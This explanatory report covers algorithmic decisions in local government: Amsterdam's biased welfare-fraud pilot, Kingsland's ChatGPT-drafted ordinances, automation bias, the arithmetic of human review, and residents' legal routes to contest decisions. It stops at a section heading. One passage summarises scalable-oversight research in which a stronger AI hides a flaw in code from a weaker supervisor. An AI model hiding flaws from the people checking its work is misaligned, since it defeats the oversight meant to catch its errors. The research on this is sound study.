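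The consulting firm Deloitte and the city's data protection officer approved the project, but the Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, did not. The council wrote in March 2022 that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and that the experiment was disproportionate.

In 2023 the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 live applications. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was no better at finding applications that deserved a closer look. The bias had also reversed, and Dutch applicants and women were now more likely to be wrongly flagged. Lighthouse attributes the extra flags to a threshold that was too low, which the city could easily have raised, but had no equally simple explanation for the reversal.

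Some of the reversal may have been chance. Women were 22% more likely than men to get a wrong flag. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in six. Chance would be a less likely explanation if the rate of wrong flags were higher. The two accounts also differ on whether caseworkers reviewed the same applications in parallel, which affects how well anyone could compare the caseworkers' decisions with the model's.

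Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted another 12 months of testing. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped it in November 2023 and later said he would have found such a biased algorithm very hard to justify. The city roughly estimated that the project had cost about €535,000. Amsterdam went back to using its caseworkers, whose decisions its own test had found to be biased.

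The pilot served its purpose, because it revealed a problem that the earlier tests had missed, and relatively few people were affected. Hilde Weerts, a researcher interviewed in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, says that people can only really establish discrimination once it has happened. If she is right, a system that passes its tests before launch still needs to be checked afterwards.

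Even here the outside audit was incomplete. Amsterdam released the code at once, which surprised reporters used to months or years of refusals, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. But data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and sent back totals that they had to trust. They saw no sign of tampering, but the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results. If it had committed to each version of the model and data, it could at least have shown which ones it was using.

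### Deciding who sees what

Amsterdam chose to be open. For agencies that don't want to be, Cofone and Strandburg propose that a suspicious error profile should trigger disclosures in stages.

Suppose a benefits system wrongly cuts off 7% of qualifying households with irregular earnings and almost nobody else. The agency might have to disclose where its training data came from and what goal it gave the system. If those disclosures raised further doubts, it might have to release parts of the code and, finally, let an auditor examine the model. The agency could give some of this material to a court under an order that bars the other side's experts from sharing it. If the agency had never measured how the system's errors were distributed, lawmakers could ban the system until it did.

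The error profile is the weak point, since the operator usually calculates it from its own test data. After the reweighting, Smart Check would have looked fair on the measure the city had chosen. The scheme would work better if agencies had to update their figures from random checks of live decisions. Auditors also have their own interests, and Cofone and Strandburg advise paying attention to who funds them.

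Several Dutch cities publish registers of their algorithms. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) tested how much outsiders could learn from one of these registers, in which an unnamed city listed 18 systems in use. They chose Avola, a program that applies the written rules of welfare law to help caseworkers decide who qualifies, and recruited eight people from the city's staff, the ombudsman's office and campaign groups.

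The researchers used the register and other documents to map Avola and everyone around it, and participants added what was missing. Following a method from industrial safety, the team then started with a harm, such as wrongly denying someone benefits, listed the controls that should prevent it, and worked out how each could fail. In one scenario, Avola reads an out-of-date record and the caseworker accepts the result. The applicant complains, but the city handles complaints one at a time, so nobody notices that other people have the same problem. An ombudsman asks how the city tested the program and learns only that "legal tests" took place.

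These failures are possible, but the team did not observe them. It did find a gap when it obtained the city's human rights assessment, which the register mentioned only with a "yes". When asked how it measured Avola's errors, the city had answered that they were "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them, a claim nobody can check without a number.

A register can also go out of date. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry for Smart Check, last changed in September 2025, correctly lists the model as out of use. But it still states that the model treats most groups more equally than the existing process and selects cases better than staff do, and it omits the pilot's results, which contradicted both claims. The register's *Municipality of Amsterdam* list includes a face-comparison system that the city classes as "impactful", but the field for an impact assessment is blank.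 The city may have done an assessment and not recorded it. Registers are still useful because auditors need to know that a system exists before they can ask for documents about it.

### Can another AI do the auditing?

An AI auditor could write thousands of altered permit applications overnight and compare the system's answers. Noticing that an approval has become a refusal takes little judgement and is easier than deciding whether a single answer is right.

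*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested whether an AI judge could tell if responses in conversations about health met a written criterion. When the researchers reversed a response, the verdict should have reversed too, but it did so in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. Random verdicts would have reversed in about 50%. The AI judge often gave the same verdict whatever the response said, apparently because it was reacting to the wording of the criterion.

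Legal questions may be no easier for an AI auditor. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) gave models the exam for members of Poland's public procurement appeal board. They averaged below 40% accuracy on substance, and their written decisions cited provisions that do not exist. Models have improved a great deal since, but a city would still need to test an AI auditor on cases with known answers before relying on it.

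Two models may also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked wrong answers at random, they would have agreed a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

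Errors shared by both systems could badly weaken an audit that compares their decisions. The imaginary city's system makes 1,000 errors in 100,000 yes-or-no decisions. If a second system were also wrong 1% of the time, but independently, it would repeat only about 10 of those errors, and the city could find the other 990 by checking the decisions on which the systems disagree. If it repeated 600, the city would find only 400 this way. A city can measure how many errors the systems share by running both on files that experts have already decided.

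An AI may be more useful if it helps a person judge than if it judges alone. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes a model trained to criticise code. The model caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported some that did not exist. People working with the model found about as many bugs as it did alone and raised fewer false alarms.

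In a *debate*, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), the debaters could read a story that the judges could not see. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without any help. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) examines how well supervision works as the supervised AI becomes more capable than its supervisor. When the supervised AI was 400 points stronger on the scale used to rate chess players, supervision succeeded in about 52% of debates, and in only about 10% of games where the stronger AI hid a flaw in computer code.

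Debate would probably suit a permit dispute that depends on a clause in the building code, since each side can quote the text and the judge can check it. Debate would not have saved the parking garage with the missing repair record, because both debaters would have read the same database.

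## Do human reviewers catch its mistakes?

Human reviewers catch some mistakes, miss others, and overturn some correct decisions. In *human review*, a person with the power to change a decision checks it before or after it takes effect. Many cities rely on this as their main safeguard, but few measure how well it works. A small city in Georgia has unintentionally produced one of the most detailed records of how it can work in practice.

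### Kingsland's ordinances

Kingsland has about 20,000 residents. Lee Spell has been its city manager since 2014 and often also does the work of a lawyer or press officer. In autumn 2026 the reporter Steven Hsieh asked more than 120 local governments for the chatbot sessions behind their laws. Some refused and a few sent screenshots, but Spell sent his entire ChatGPT history, which contained 1,974 sessions from November 2023 to September 2026. Hsieh described the sessions in Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026).

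In December 2025 Spell had heard talk of a data centre, but Kingsland had no rules for one. He found regulations proposed in DeKalb County, near Atlanta, and told ChatGPT to rewrite them for Kingsland. It produced a draft in under a minute. On 9 March 2026 the council passed the ordinance 3–0, after one member said they didn't know who had put it together but that it was "really good work". DeKalb's commissioners considered their proposal for about a year and unanimously rejected it, according to WABE's *DeKalb Commission denies data center regulations* (2026).

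Parts of the draft ordinance did not suit Kingsland. It restricted the largest data centres to light and heavy industrial districts, but the city's code has no heavy industrial district, according to Tom's Hardware's *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance*. It also let the city manager approve alternatives to the required cooling system, a power that Kingsland usually gives to its council or planning commission.

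The council eventually rescinded the ordinance because it had not held a public hearing. GPB's *Jones County rescinds zoning ordinances around data centers* (2025) reports that Georgia law requires a hearing before a zoning change, and a newspaper notice 15 to 45 days before the hearing. Emily Floore, director of the environmental group St. Marys Riverkeeper, told Spell in April that Kingsland had not held one. Raw Story's *'Reword this without sound like we broke the law'* (2026) reports that Spell asked ChatGPT later that day for help with an email to Floore, using the words in that title.

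By then a businessman, Kirk Tovey, had asked the city to rezone land for an industrial park that could include data centres. He withdrew the request on 4 May, after the commander of a nearby submarine base asked for a delay. The same day, Kingsland proposed suspending the ordinance for 90 days. The city said in its public notice that staff needed to look again at how the rules fitted the zoning code, and Spell apologised for an "unintentional procedural oversight", according to News4JAX's *Kingsland to reconsider data center rules* (2026). ChatGPT had drafted the apology, and Spell had asked it whether the text looked AI-created. A week later the council rescinded the ordinance 4–0 and stopped accepting data centre applications for a year.

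Spell says the law may not have required a hearing, because the ordinance did not explicitly amend the zoning code. If the law did require one, the omission was more the city's mistake than ChatGPT's. Jones County, also in Georgia, rescinded its own data centre rules in 2025 because it had not given residents proper notice. GPB's report does not suggest that AI was involved in that case.

A water ordinance gives clearer evidence about human review. In October 2025 Spell asked ChatGPT for rules on backflow, which is water running the wrong way through pipes and into the public supply. ChatGPT wrote them, then offered a fuller version, a resolution setting fees, and a guide for staff and customers, and Spell answered "yes" each time. The conversation took three minutes, according to the Uruguayan newspaper El País, and the council approved the package almost unchanged two weeks later.

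Brian Gaddy, the city's water superintendent, told Hsieh that he had read the ordinance before the vote. But he did not recognise a $50 inspection fee, and said a $25 annual registration fee was an error because people were supposed to pay it only once. If the fees appeared only in the separate resolution, Gaddy may have missed them because he read the ordinance instead.

When Hsieh showed Spell that whole ordinances had come from ChatGPT, Spell replied that "every single ordinance does get human review". He added that if ChatGPT's text meets his needs without editing, the city uses it as written, according to AI Governance Institute's *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026). He therefore seems to have meant by "human review" that someone reads the draft and can change it. The logs can't disprove that someone read each draft, because they record what Spell typed, not what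 anyone read afterwards.

Other details suggest that ChatGPT made some of the choices. One ordinance required small homes to stand about 150 metres from existing subdivisions, and Spell could not remember whether he or ChatGPT had picked the distance. When Hsieh asked for the reasons behind part of a resolution that suspended apartment construction, Spell told him to ask GPT.

The council did not know that a chatbot had written the drafts. Councillors in Porto Alegre, Brazil, had not known either when they voted on an ordinance written by ChatGPT in 2023. Jeantet and Savarese (2023) report in *Brazilian city enacts an ordinance secretly written by a surprising new staffer* that a councilman submitted the unedited proposal, which was about stolen water meters, and revealed its origin only after it had passed. Kingsland may be unusual mainly because it released its logs.

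### How often people follow bad advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. It can lead people to act on wrong advice, or to miss a problem because the machine gave no warning. The opposite mistake, *algorithm aversion*, is rejecting sound advice because it comes from a machine.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared how 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries used advice from an algorithm or a human analyst. Each person tried to identify a military target, received the advice, and could then change their answer. The cadets were better than the public at judging when to trust the algorithm. Their training may explain this, but the researchers can't prove it, and fewer than half of the cadets they invited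 took part.

These participants had committed to an answer before they saw any advice. An official who starts from a finished assessment, as in Abu Dhabi's food-import pilot, has no earlier answer to defend.

Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more of these errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. This suggests that officials in the imaginary city would be prone to these errors, because they would see about 99 sound decisions for every wrong one.

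Advice can make people more accurate overall while making some errors harder to catch. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions alone and with the help of a language model. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the model's help. When they judged that a source cited by the model supported its answer, they adopted correct advice 77% of the time, compared with 34% when they judged that it didn't. But they also resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time, compared with 92%. The citations may not have caused the whole difference, because physicians who already found an answer convincing may have been more willing to accept its source. Still, linking each finding to a regulation could make a permit officer more likely to accept both correct and incorrect findings.

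Caseworkers who help people claim benefits have gained from AI too. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) set out to measure how a chatbot's accuracy affects that of nonprofit caseworkers, who often have to guide clients through a dozen or more programmes. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that in a randomised trial in Los Angeles, a chatbot raised caseworkers' accuracy by an average of 40%, with the largest gains on the hardest cases. Caseworkers are presumably also least able to recognise a wrong answer in those cases. In a 14-week pilot that followed caseworkers in their ordinary work, they tended to use the chatbot less over time.

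Some studies find little or no automation bias. In a Dutch experiment, 1,345 civil servants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. They took part shortly after a scandal over an algorithm used in childcare benefits, which may have made them wary of algorithms.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) offers a partial explanation for the mixed results. It found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine had recruited online workers for tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias used experts on tasks from their own field. When experts did show bias on realistic tasks, it was much weaker.

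A trained permit officer is therefore probably harder to mislead than someone paid to take part in an online experiment. But participants in an experiment know they are being studied, and they don't have another 270 files to finish that day. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the size of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

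Reviewers may find discrimination especially hard to spot. In an experiment with about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, EU Policy Lab (2025) found that participants were just as likely to follow advice from a discriminatory AI as from one designed to be fair. A reviewer who sees one file at a time may see no sign of discrimination, because each refusal can look reasonable even when the system refuses one group far too often.

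Most of these experiments test whether advice improves a person's decisions. Officials in a city with an accurate system also need to know whether adding a person leads to better decisions than the system makes alone, which is a harder improvement to achieve.

### How review can add errors

The imaginary city's system makes 100,000 yes-or-no decisions a year and gets 1,000 of them wrong. Suppose an official reviews every decision, catches 90% of the errors and rejects 5% of the correct decisions.

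| | Wrong decisions | Sound decisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 |
| Flagged by the reviewer | 900 | 4,950 |
| Left alone | 100 | 94,050 |

About 15% of the flags are justified. If every flag reverses a decision, the reviewer corrects 900 errors and creates 4,950 new ones. With the 100 errors the reviewer misses, the city ends up with 5,050 errors instead of 1,000.

In general, let e be the share of decisions that are wrong, c the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and f the share of sound decisions that the reviewer wrongly rejects. Review reduces the number of errors only if

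ce > f(1 − e)

With e = 0.01 and c = 0.9, review reduces errors only if f is below about 0.9%. If the system got 10% of its decisions wrong, the same reviewer would reduce errors as long as f was below 10%. A review process that reduced a crude system's errors can therefore add errors if the city switches to a much more accurate system without changing the process.

The city has several ways to avoid this.

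| Arrangement | Files read | Errors left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No review | 0 | 1,000 |
| Review everything, reverse every flagged decision | 100,000 | 5,050 |
| Send flagged decisions to a second reviewer | 105,850 | 438 |
| Review only the 2,000 riskiest decisions | 2,000 | 720 |
| Review everything, reverse only on new evidence | 100,000 | 595 |

In the third row, a second reviewer decides the 5,850 flagged cases afresh, with the same error rates as the first, and confirms 810 of the 900 justified flags but only about 248 of the 4,950 unjustified ones. This result depends on the second reviewer judging independently. If the first reviewer's objection sways them and they confirm a fifth of the unjustified flags, the city ends up with 1,180 errors, more than it would have had with no review. Two people who look at the same photograph, as in Adelaide's check of parking fines, may also make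 the same mistake.

The fourth row assumes that the city can pick out 2,000 decisions that contain 400 of the errors. The reviewer corrects 360 of them and creates 80 new ones. The city could choose cases in which documents are missing, two models disagree or the property type is unusual. Errors would make up a fifth of what the reviewer sees, instead of a hundredth, which should help the reviewer stay alert. But a false record can produce a decision that looks routine, so the city would still need to check some of the remaining 98,000 at random.

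The last row assumes that a reviewer can reverse a decision only with evidence from outside the file, such as a contractor's invoice or a site visit, and that this rule cuts wrongful reversals from 5% to 0.5%. It also optimistically assumes that the reviewer still catches 90% of the errors. Reading the file alone would not reveal errors like the garage's missing repair record.

These totals treat all errors as equally bad. Suppose all 100,000 decisions are to cut off a household's benefit. The reviewer who reverses every flagged decision lets 900 qualifying households and 4,950 unqualified ones keep their payments. The city should accept that trade if wrongly cutting off a household is more than 5.5 times as bad as wrongly paying one. It might well decide otherwise for parking fines.

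### Does a promise of review make bad systems acceptable?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight. He argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require, because they defer to an algorithm's bad advice and override its good advice. He also argued that the policies can make things worse, because a promise of oversight reassures the public and so helps agencies adopt algorithms they couldn't otherwise justify. If an algorithm then causes harm, the agency or its supplier can blame the official who was supposed to catch the mistake.

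Green would require the agency to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed kind of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's case before it could go ahead.

Officials use human review as a reassurance. Spell did, and so did two mayors in Washington state, according to OPB's *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (2025). Centralia, a small city in Missouri, went further in September 2026 and legally required staff to verify the accuracy of AI-generated content, as KBIA's *'An extra layer of protection'* (2026) reports. The rule is sensible, but residents can't tell from it how many errors the staff will find.

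A requirement that humans review AI output can also help a government keep records secret. Kentucky Attorney General's *25-ORD-365* (2025) describes a dispute in which a metro government argued that an employee's whole ChatGPT history is always a preliminary draft, because its policies require human review of everything AI generates. Kentucky law protects some preliminary drafts from disclosure. If every city won with this argument, nobody could do for another city what Hsieh did for Kingsland.

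The law often treats a decision differently once a person takes part. European data protection law, for instance, gives people special rights over decisions based solely on automated processing. *Automation bias in public administration* argues that the division between "fully automated" and "human" decisions is untenable. If an official signs whatever the software recommends, the resident may lose those rights even though the software still decides in effect.

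One reply to Green is that human oversight sometimes works, and its failures are a reason to test it. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* argues this and cites cases in which human operators successfully intervened. Green's position is similar, since he also wants evidence that oversight works before an agency relies on it.

Another reply is that much of the evidence comes from people who had little reason to care about the task, and that trained professionals do better. The West Point results and the studies of experts partly support this. A third reply is that a human reviewer is useful for more than catching errors, because a resident can explain an unusual situation to a person and ask for leniency.

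Green's alternative also has a weakness, because the bodies that approve systems are made up of people too. Kingsland's council, one such body, praised a draft that named a district the city reportedly lacks. Still, a council with months to study one system and its test results would have an easier task than an official with hundreds of files a day. The replies give a city reason to hope that its reviewers will do well, but the city still needs to check, because results from cadets and physicians are weak evidence of how well reviewers in a particular permit office will do.

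### What reviewers need

One full-time reviewer who works 1,700 hours a year would have about one minute for each of the imaginary city's 100,000 decisions. Spending ten minutes on each decision would take about ten reviewers. If the city sent one reviewer only the 2,000 riskiest decisions, the reviewer could spend 51 minutes on each, long enough to call the owner of a parking garage and ask about repairs.

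The reviewer also needs information that the system lacked, or at least access to someone who has it. In Kingsland, Floore knew about the missing hearing and Gaddy knew what the fees should be, but only the council could vote the texts down. A committee might have brought these people together. According to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Should officials use AI to write laws?*, Dana Barrett, a commissioner in Fulton County, Georgia, wants a committee to debate and edit AI drafts there. A committee would be more likely to find an error like Gaddy's if it asked the superintendent to confirm each fee than if it sent him the whole package for comment.

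Officials could decide some of the cases themselves before they see the system's answers. This takes longer, but it gives them an opinion to compare with each answer, as the cadets had. It also shows how often officials and the system disagree when neither has influenced the other.

Reviewers must also be free to disagree with the system. If rejecting its answer takes a written justification and a supervisor's approval, while accepting it takes one click, a tired official will probably accept it. But the city can't just make rejection effortless, because careless reversals produced the 5,050 errors. It could ask for a one-line reason for accepting or rejecting an answer, and send disagreements to a second reviewer without counting them against the first.

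How often reviewers disagree with the system can show whether they are missing its mistakes. If the system is wrong 1% of the time, a reviewer who has approved 1,000 randomly chosen decisions in a row has probably missed about ten errors.

The city can measure reviewers' vigilance directly by planting errors in their queue. It adds decisions it knows to be wrong, counts how many the reviewers catch, and removes the rest before they affect anyone. Airports do something similar when they insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. If reviewers catch 150 of 200 planted errors, their estimated catch rate is 75%, with a 95% interval of roughly 68% to 81%. The city should also include decisions that experts have already judged sound, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

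Planted errors show how well reviewers catch real mistakes only to the extent that they resemble them. Reviewers may easily spot a permit with the wrong street name and still miss a plausible misreading of the building code. The city can plant copies of errors that reviewers have missed before. New York, for example, could use its mistaken bus-camera tickets, which a person had reviewed. A city can also report the catch rate separately for each kind of error. If reviewers find nearly all the planted misreadings of the code but few of the planted false records, the city would probably gain more from site visits than from having a second person read the same files.

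## How can a resident contest a decision?

Even a city with good audits and alert reviewers will make some wrong decisions, and the people who receive them have the strongest reason to object. A resident can usually ask the city to reconsider, appeal to a tribunal or court, or complain to an ombudsman. All of these depend on information the city holds, so a resident who has these rights may still not know what to object to.

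### One refused application

Suppose a couple apply to build a garage three metres from their boundary, in a city that requires two. They bought a two-metre strip of their neighbour's garden in 2022, but the city's map still shows the old boundary, so the automated urban manager measures one metre and refuses the application.

The couple may not know that software took the measurement. A letter signed by an official doesn't reveal it, and a public register of algorithms won't show which system handled their application. Disclosure laws cover only some cases. Texas requires its local governments to disclose certain AI interactions, according to the law firm Jones Walker's *AI in City Hall* (2026), while the AI rules in several other states mainly cover state agencies. A rule about interactions may cover a chatbot but not a letter that an official signs after reading the software's assessment.

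The mistake is much easier for the couple to find if the letter gives a specific reason. They would spot it at once if the reason were "one metre from the boundary, minimum two", but not if it were only "does not comply with the zoning code". With a counterfactual explanation, such as that the city would have approved a garage one metre further from the boundary, they could still work out that the city has the boundary in the wrong place.

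The couple then need the map and the measurement. If an agent consulted several databases, the city may have no single file showing what the agent read. Jones Walker warns that AI can influence decisions that are then difficult to reconstruct. In Florida, prompts, outputs and logs may count as public records, depending on what they contain and how officials used them. But the rules on how long the city must keep a record are separate from the rules on whether it must release it, so the couple might learn that the log was a public record and that the city had lawfully deleted it.

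Once the resident has the map, they can ask for a new decision. This will help only if the new official can accept the deed to the strip as evidence and overrule the map. An official who just runs the application again will get the same refusal, however independent they are of the first.

If the city still refuses, the couple can appeal. A tribunal that rehears the facts can read the deed and decide for itself where the boundary lies. A court that reviews only whether the city acted lawfully may limit itself to the papers the city had at the time, and may send the case back instead of granting the permit. Without a log, the judge may not be able to tell whether the city considered the deed.

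An ombudsman usually charges nothing, can ask the city for documents, and might notice that 40 other households have complained about the same map. However, most ombudsmen can only recommend a remedy, and they can't learn much if the city never recorded how it tested the software. A complaint often doesn't extend the deadline for an appeal, so a couple who wait for the ombudsman may lose their chance to go to court.

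### Equally good models that disagree

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that should, by a decision-maker's own standards, persuade it to reverse a decision. The least familiar is *predictive multiplicity*, in which equally well-supported models give different predictions for the same person or property.

Developers make many arbitrary choices when they train a model, including the random numbers that training starts from. Different choices produce different models, which may be about equally accurate overall. Suppose a city trains 100 models in this way to judge parking garages. For one garage, 70 say "close" and 30 say "leave open". If the evidence warrants closure, 30 models are wrong, and if it doesn't, 70 are. A model picked at random is therefore wrong about this garage with a probability of at least

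θ = min(share that say "close", share that say "leave open")

which is 30% here. The result assumes that the records are correct and that the city has no good reason to prefer the model it picked.

This is weaker evidence for the owner than it may appear, because the 30% measures how unreliable the method is for this garage, not the chance that the closure was wrong. If the models are usually right, a 70–30 majority for closure slightly favours the city. The owner would have a much better case if only 10 of the 100 models recommended closure and the city happened to be using one of them. Even if all 100 models agreed, the decision could be wrong, since they would all miss a repair that the database omits.

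The estimate also tends to be too low when the city trains only a few models. If the full range of possible models is evenly split, θ is 50%. Two models picked at random will agree half the time, giving an estimate of zero, and disagree half the time, giving 50%, so the average estimate is only 25%.

A garage owner can't train 100 models, but a city could do it cheaply for a risk score calculated from a table of facts. Freiesleben and colleagues want decision-makers to report how much the models disagree in each person's case. The city would pick the models at random and without using that person's data, so that it couldn't choose ones that agree with its decision. No one will train 100 large language models for a permit office, but the city could run the case through several existing ones. The theorem wouldn't strictly apply then, and those models may share the same errors.

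Disagreement between models may be most useful for choosing which cases to review more closely. If all the estimates lie just above or below the threshold, the case is probably borderline. If some are far above it and others far below, the models may have been trained on few similar cases, and a site visit could be more informative than further modelling.

### Wrong data

A resident has a better chance of proving that the data were wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that a decision should be overturned if the correct data would have changed the model's output. The city can hardly object that its model might be wrong about the corrected case, because that would cast doubt on its other decisions too.

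The couple need only their deed and a tape measure, because the rule sets a fixed distance. The owner of the parking garage with the unrecorded repair has a harder task, because an invoice shows that the repair happened but not that it would have changed the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues would give people *what-if access*, a limited number of chances to submit different data and see the result. The owner would enter the repair, see the estimated risk fall from 30% to 5%, and have a strong case for reopening.

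Suppliers may resist letting residents query a model because enough queries could reveal how it works or which answers get approved. A city could address that objection by running the corrected case itself and giving the owner the result.

Some errors are hard to prove even when the resident can see the data. A person confused with somebody of the same name has to show that a court judgment isn't theirs. If an AI read the data from a drawing or a contract, the resident needs to see both the original document and what the system extracted from it, because the system may have read 2.3 metres as 1.3.

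### Facts the system never considered

New information can mean that the city should reverse a decision that was sound on the recorded facts. Freiesleben and colleagues call such information *overruling evidence*. In their example, a student accused of cheating produces handwritten notes and earlier drafts of the essay.

Suppose the file on a different parking garage really does support a 30% risk of a serious fault. Its owner pays for an ultrasound survey, which finds nothing wrong. If such surveys pass 95% of sound garages and 20% of faulty ones, out of 1,000 garages like this one they would pass 665 sound and 60 faulty. The chance of a fault falls to 60 in 725, or about 8%. The city closes garages only when the risk is above 20%, so by its own rule it should let this one reopen.

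A risk formula can't take in a survey that its designers didn't anticipate, so a person has to judge how much the survey matters, and the owner has to persuade them. A newer, general-purpose model could read the survey and revise its estimate, which may make this kind of challenge easier. But the owner would still have to pay for the survey, and a tenant facing eviction can't afford evidence like that.

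The scheme works best when both sides want the right answer. Freiesleben and colleagues leave open who should supply the evidence and who should mediate when the two sides' interests conflict, as they might if a city were trying to cut its benefits bill. For a resident who thinks the system has misread an ordinance, the text of the ordinance and perhaps a lawyer would be more useful than many alternative models.

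### Rights to an explanation in Europe

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The article makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. For contracts and consent, paragraph 3 guarantees people human intervention, a chance to express their views and the right to contest the decision.

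A city would usually rely on a law that authorises the automation. Paragraph 3 doesn't cover that case, and that law has to contain its own "suitable measures" to protect people. Freiesleben and colleagues base much of their legal argument on paragraph 3, so their argument fits a bank better than a city.

The word "solely" in Article 22 creates another gap, since a city can say that an official made the decision. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A resident could argue by analogy that Article 22 still applies when an official signs the decision but nearly always follows the software. But SCHUFA and the lender were separate companies, and a court might not extend the ruling to a city that uses its own software.

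The same court has since explained what information people can demand. An Austrian phone company refused a customer known as CK a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), the refusal was hard to understand because CK's credit score was good. An Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to give CK meaningful information about how it reached its assessment. CK still didn't get a satisfactory explanation, and the court that was asked to enforce the ruling needed guidance on what the company had to disclose.

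The judgment, summarised in the Court of Justice's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), requires the company to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied. The person must be able to understand which of their data it used and how. The company might, for example, say how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because the person couldn't understand it. If the company claims the information contains trade secrets, it must show them to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

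If the ruling applied to the couple's case, the city would have to tell them that it had used a boundary distance of one metre. This would be harder if a large language model had made the refusal, because the city may not know which procedure the model "actually applied".

The EU's AI Act adds another right to an explanation. *Article 86*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, lets a person ask whoever uses a high-risk AI system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of its role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also covers decisions that a human makes based on the system's output.

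The right has no practical effect yet. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. The European Commission's *Omnibus VII* (2025) explained that Article 86 would bind nobody until those rules applied. The regulation adopted by the European Parliament and Council (2026) delays them until 2 December 2027 for the uses that matter most to cities. Systems already in use by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A city that installs a benefits system before December 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design might therefore owe nobody an explanation under Article 86 until August 2030.

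Even then, Article 86 won't help the couple, because the Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include building permits. The list does include deciding who qualifies for public benefits and prioritising emergency calls. Article 86 also excludes the part of the list that covers road traffic and utilities. The GDPR may change as well. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes further EU proposals that had not yet become law in August 2026.

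### Due process in the United States

The US Constitution has no special rule for automated decisions. It forbids governments from taking life, liberty or property without due process of law, and a benefit that someone already receives can count as property. Applicants have a weaker claim, so the couple might have to show that the zoning code gave the city no discretion to refuse their garage. They would probably go to the local zoning appeals board before making a constitutional claim.

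The Supreme Court set out how to decide how much process a person is due in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). The government had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits after reviewing his file, and he argued that it owed him a hearing first. The court weighed how much the payments mattered to him, the risk of a mistake and how far a hearing would reduce it, and the cost to the government. It ruled against him, partly because he could have a full hearing afterwards and partly because it thought medical reports were fairly reliable evidence. Justice William Brennan pointed out in his dissent that Eldridge's family had meanwhile lost their home and furniture.

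The two sides in *Mathews* also disagreed about the error rate. Their figures for how often the agency's decisions were reversed ranged from 3.3% to 58.6%, depending on which decisions they counted. A court today would face the same problem with a city's figures for successful appeals.

The court didn't reduce its test to arithmetic, but a simple calculation shows how accuracy affects it. Suppose a hearing costs $200 and catches 80% of wrongful cut-offs, each of which costs a household $4,000. If 1% of cut-offs are wrong, a hearing prevents an average of

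0.01 × 0.8 × $4,000 = $32

of harm, much less than it costs. So the more accurate a city's system is, the weaker a resident's claim to a hearing becomes. But if 7% of cut-offs are wrong among households with irregular earnings, a hearing for one of them prevents $224 of harm and is worth holding. The Supreme Court said that procedures should suit the generality of cases and not the rare exceptions, so a good average could cost this group its hearings.

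Houston's school district scored teachers with a program that estimated their effect on pupils' test results, and it used the scores in deciding whom to dismiss. The supplier treated the code as a trade secret, so the teachers couldn't check whether their scores were right. In 2017 a federal judge allowed their due process claim to go to trial. He suggested that the proper remedy might be to stop using the scores for such decisions, rather than to make the company reveal its secrets. The district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores the teachers couldn't verify.

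Under that remedy, the city can keep a supplier's code secret but can't use the system to take away someone's job, which avoids the long argument about whether the city must reveal the code.

### Getting the code and the assumptions

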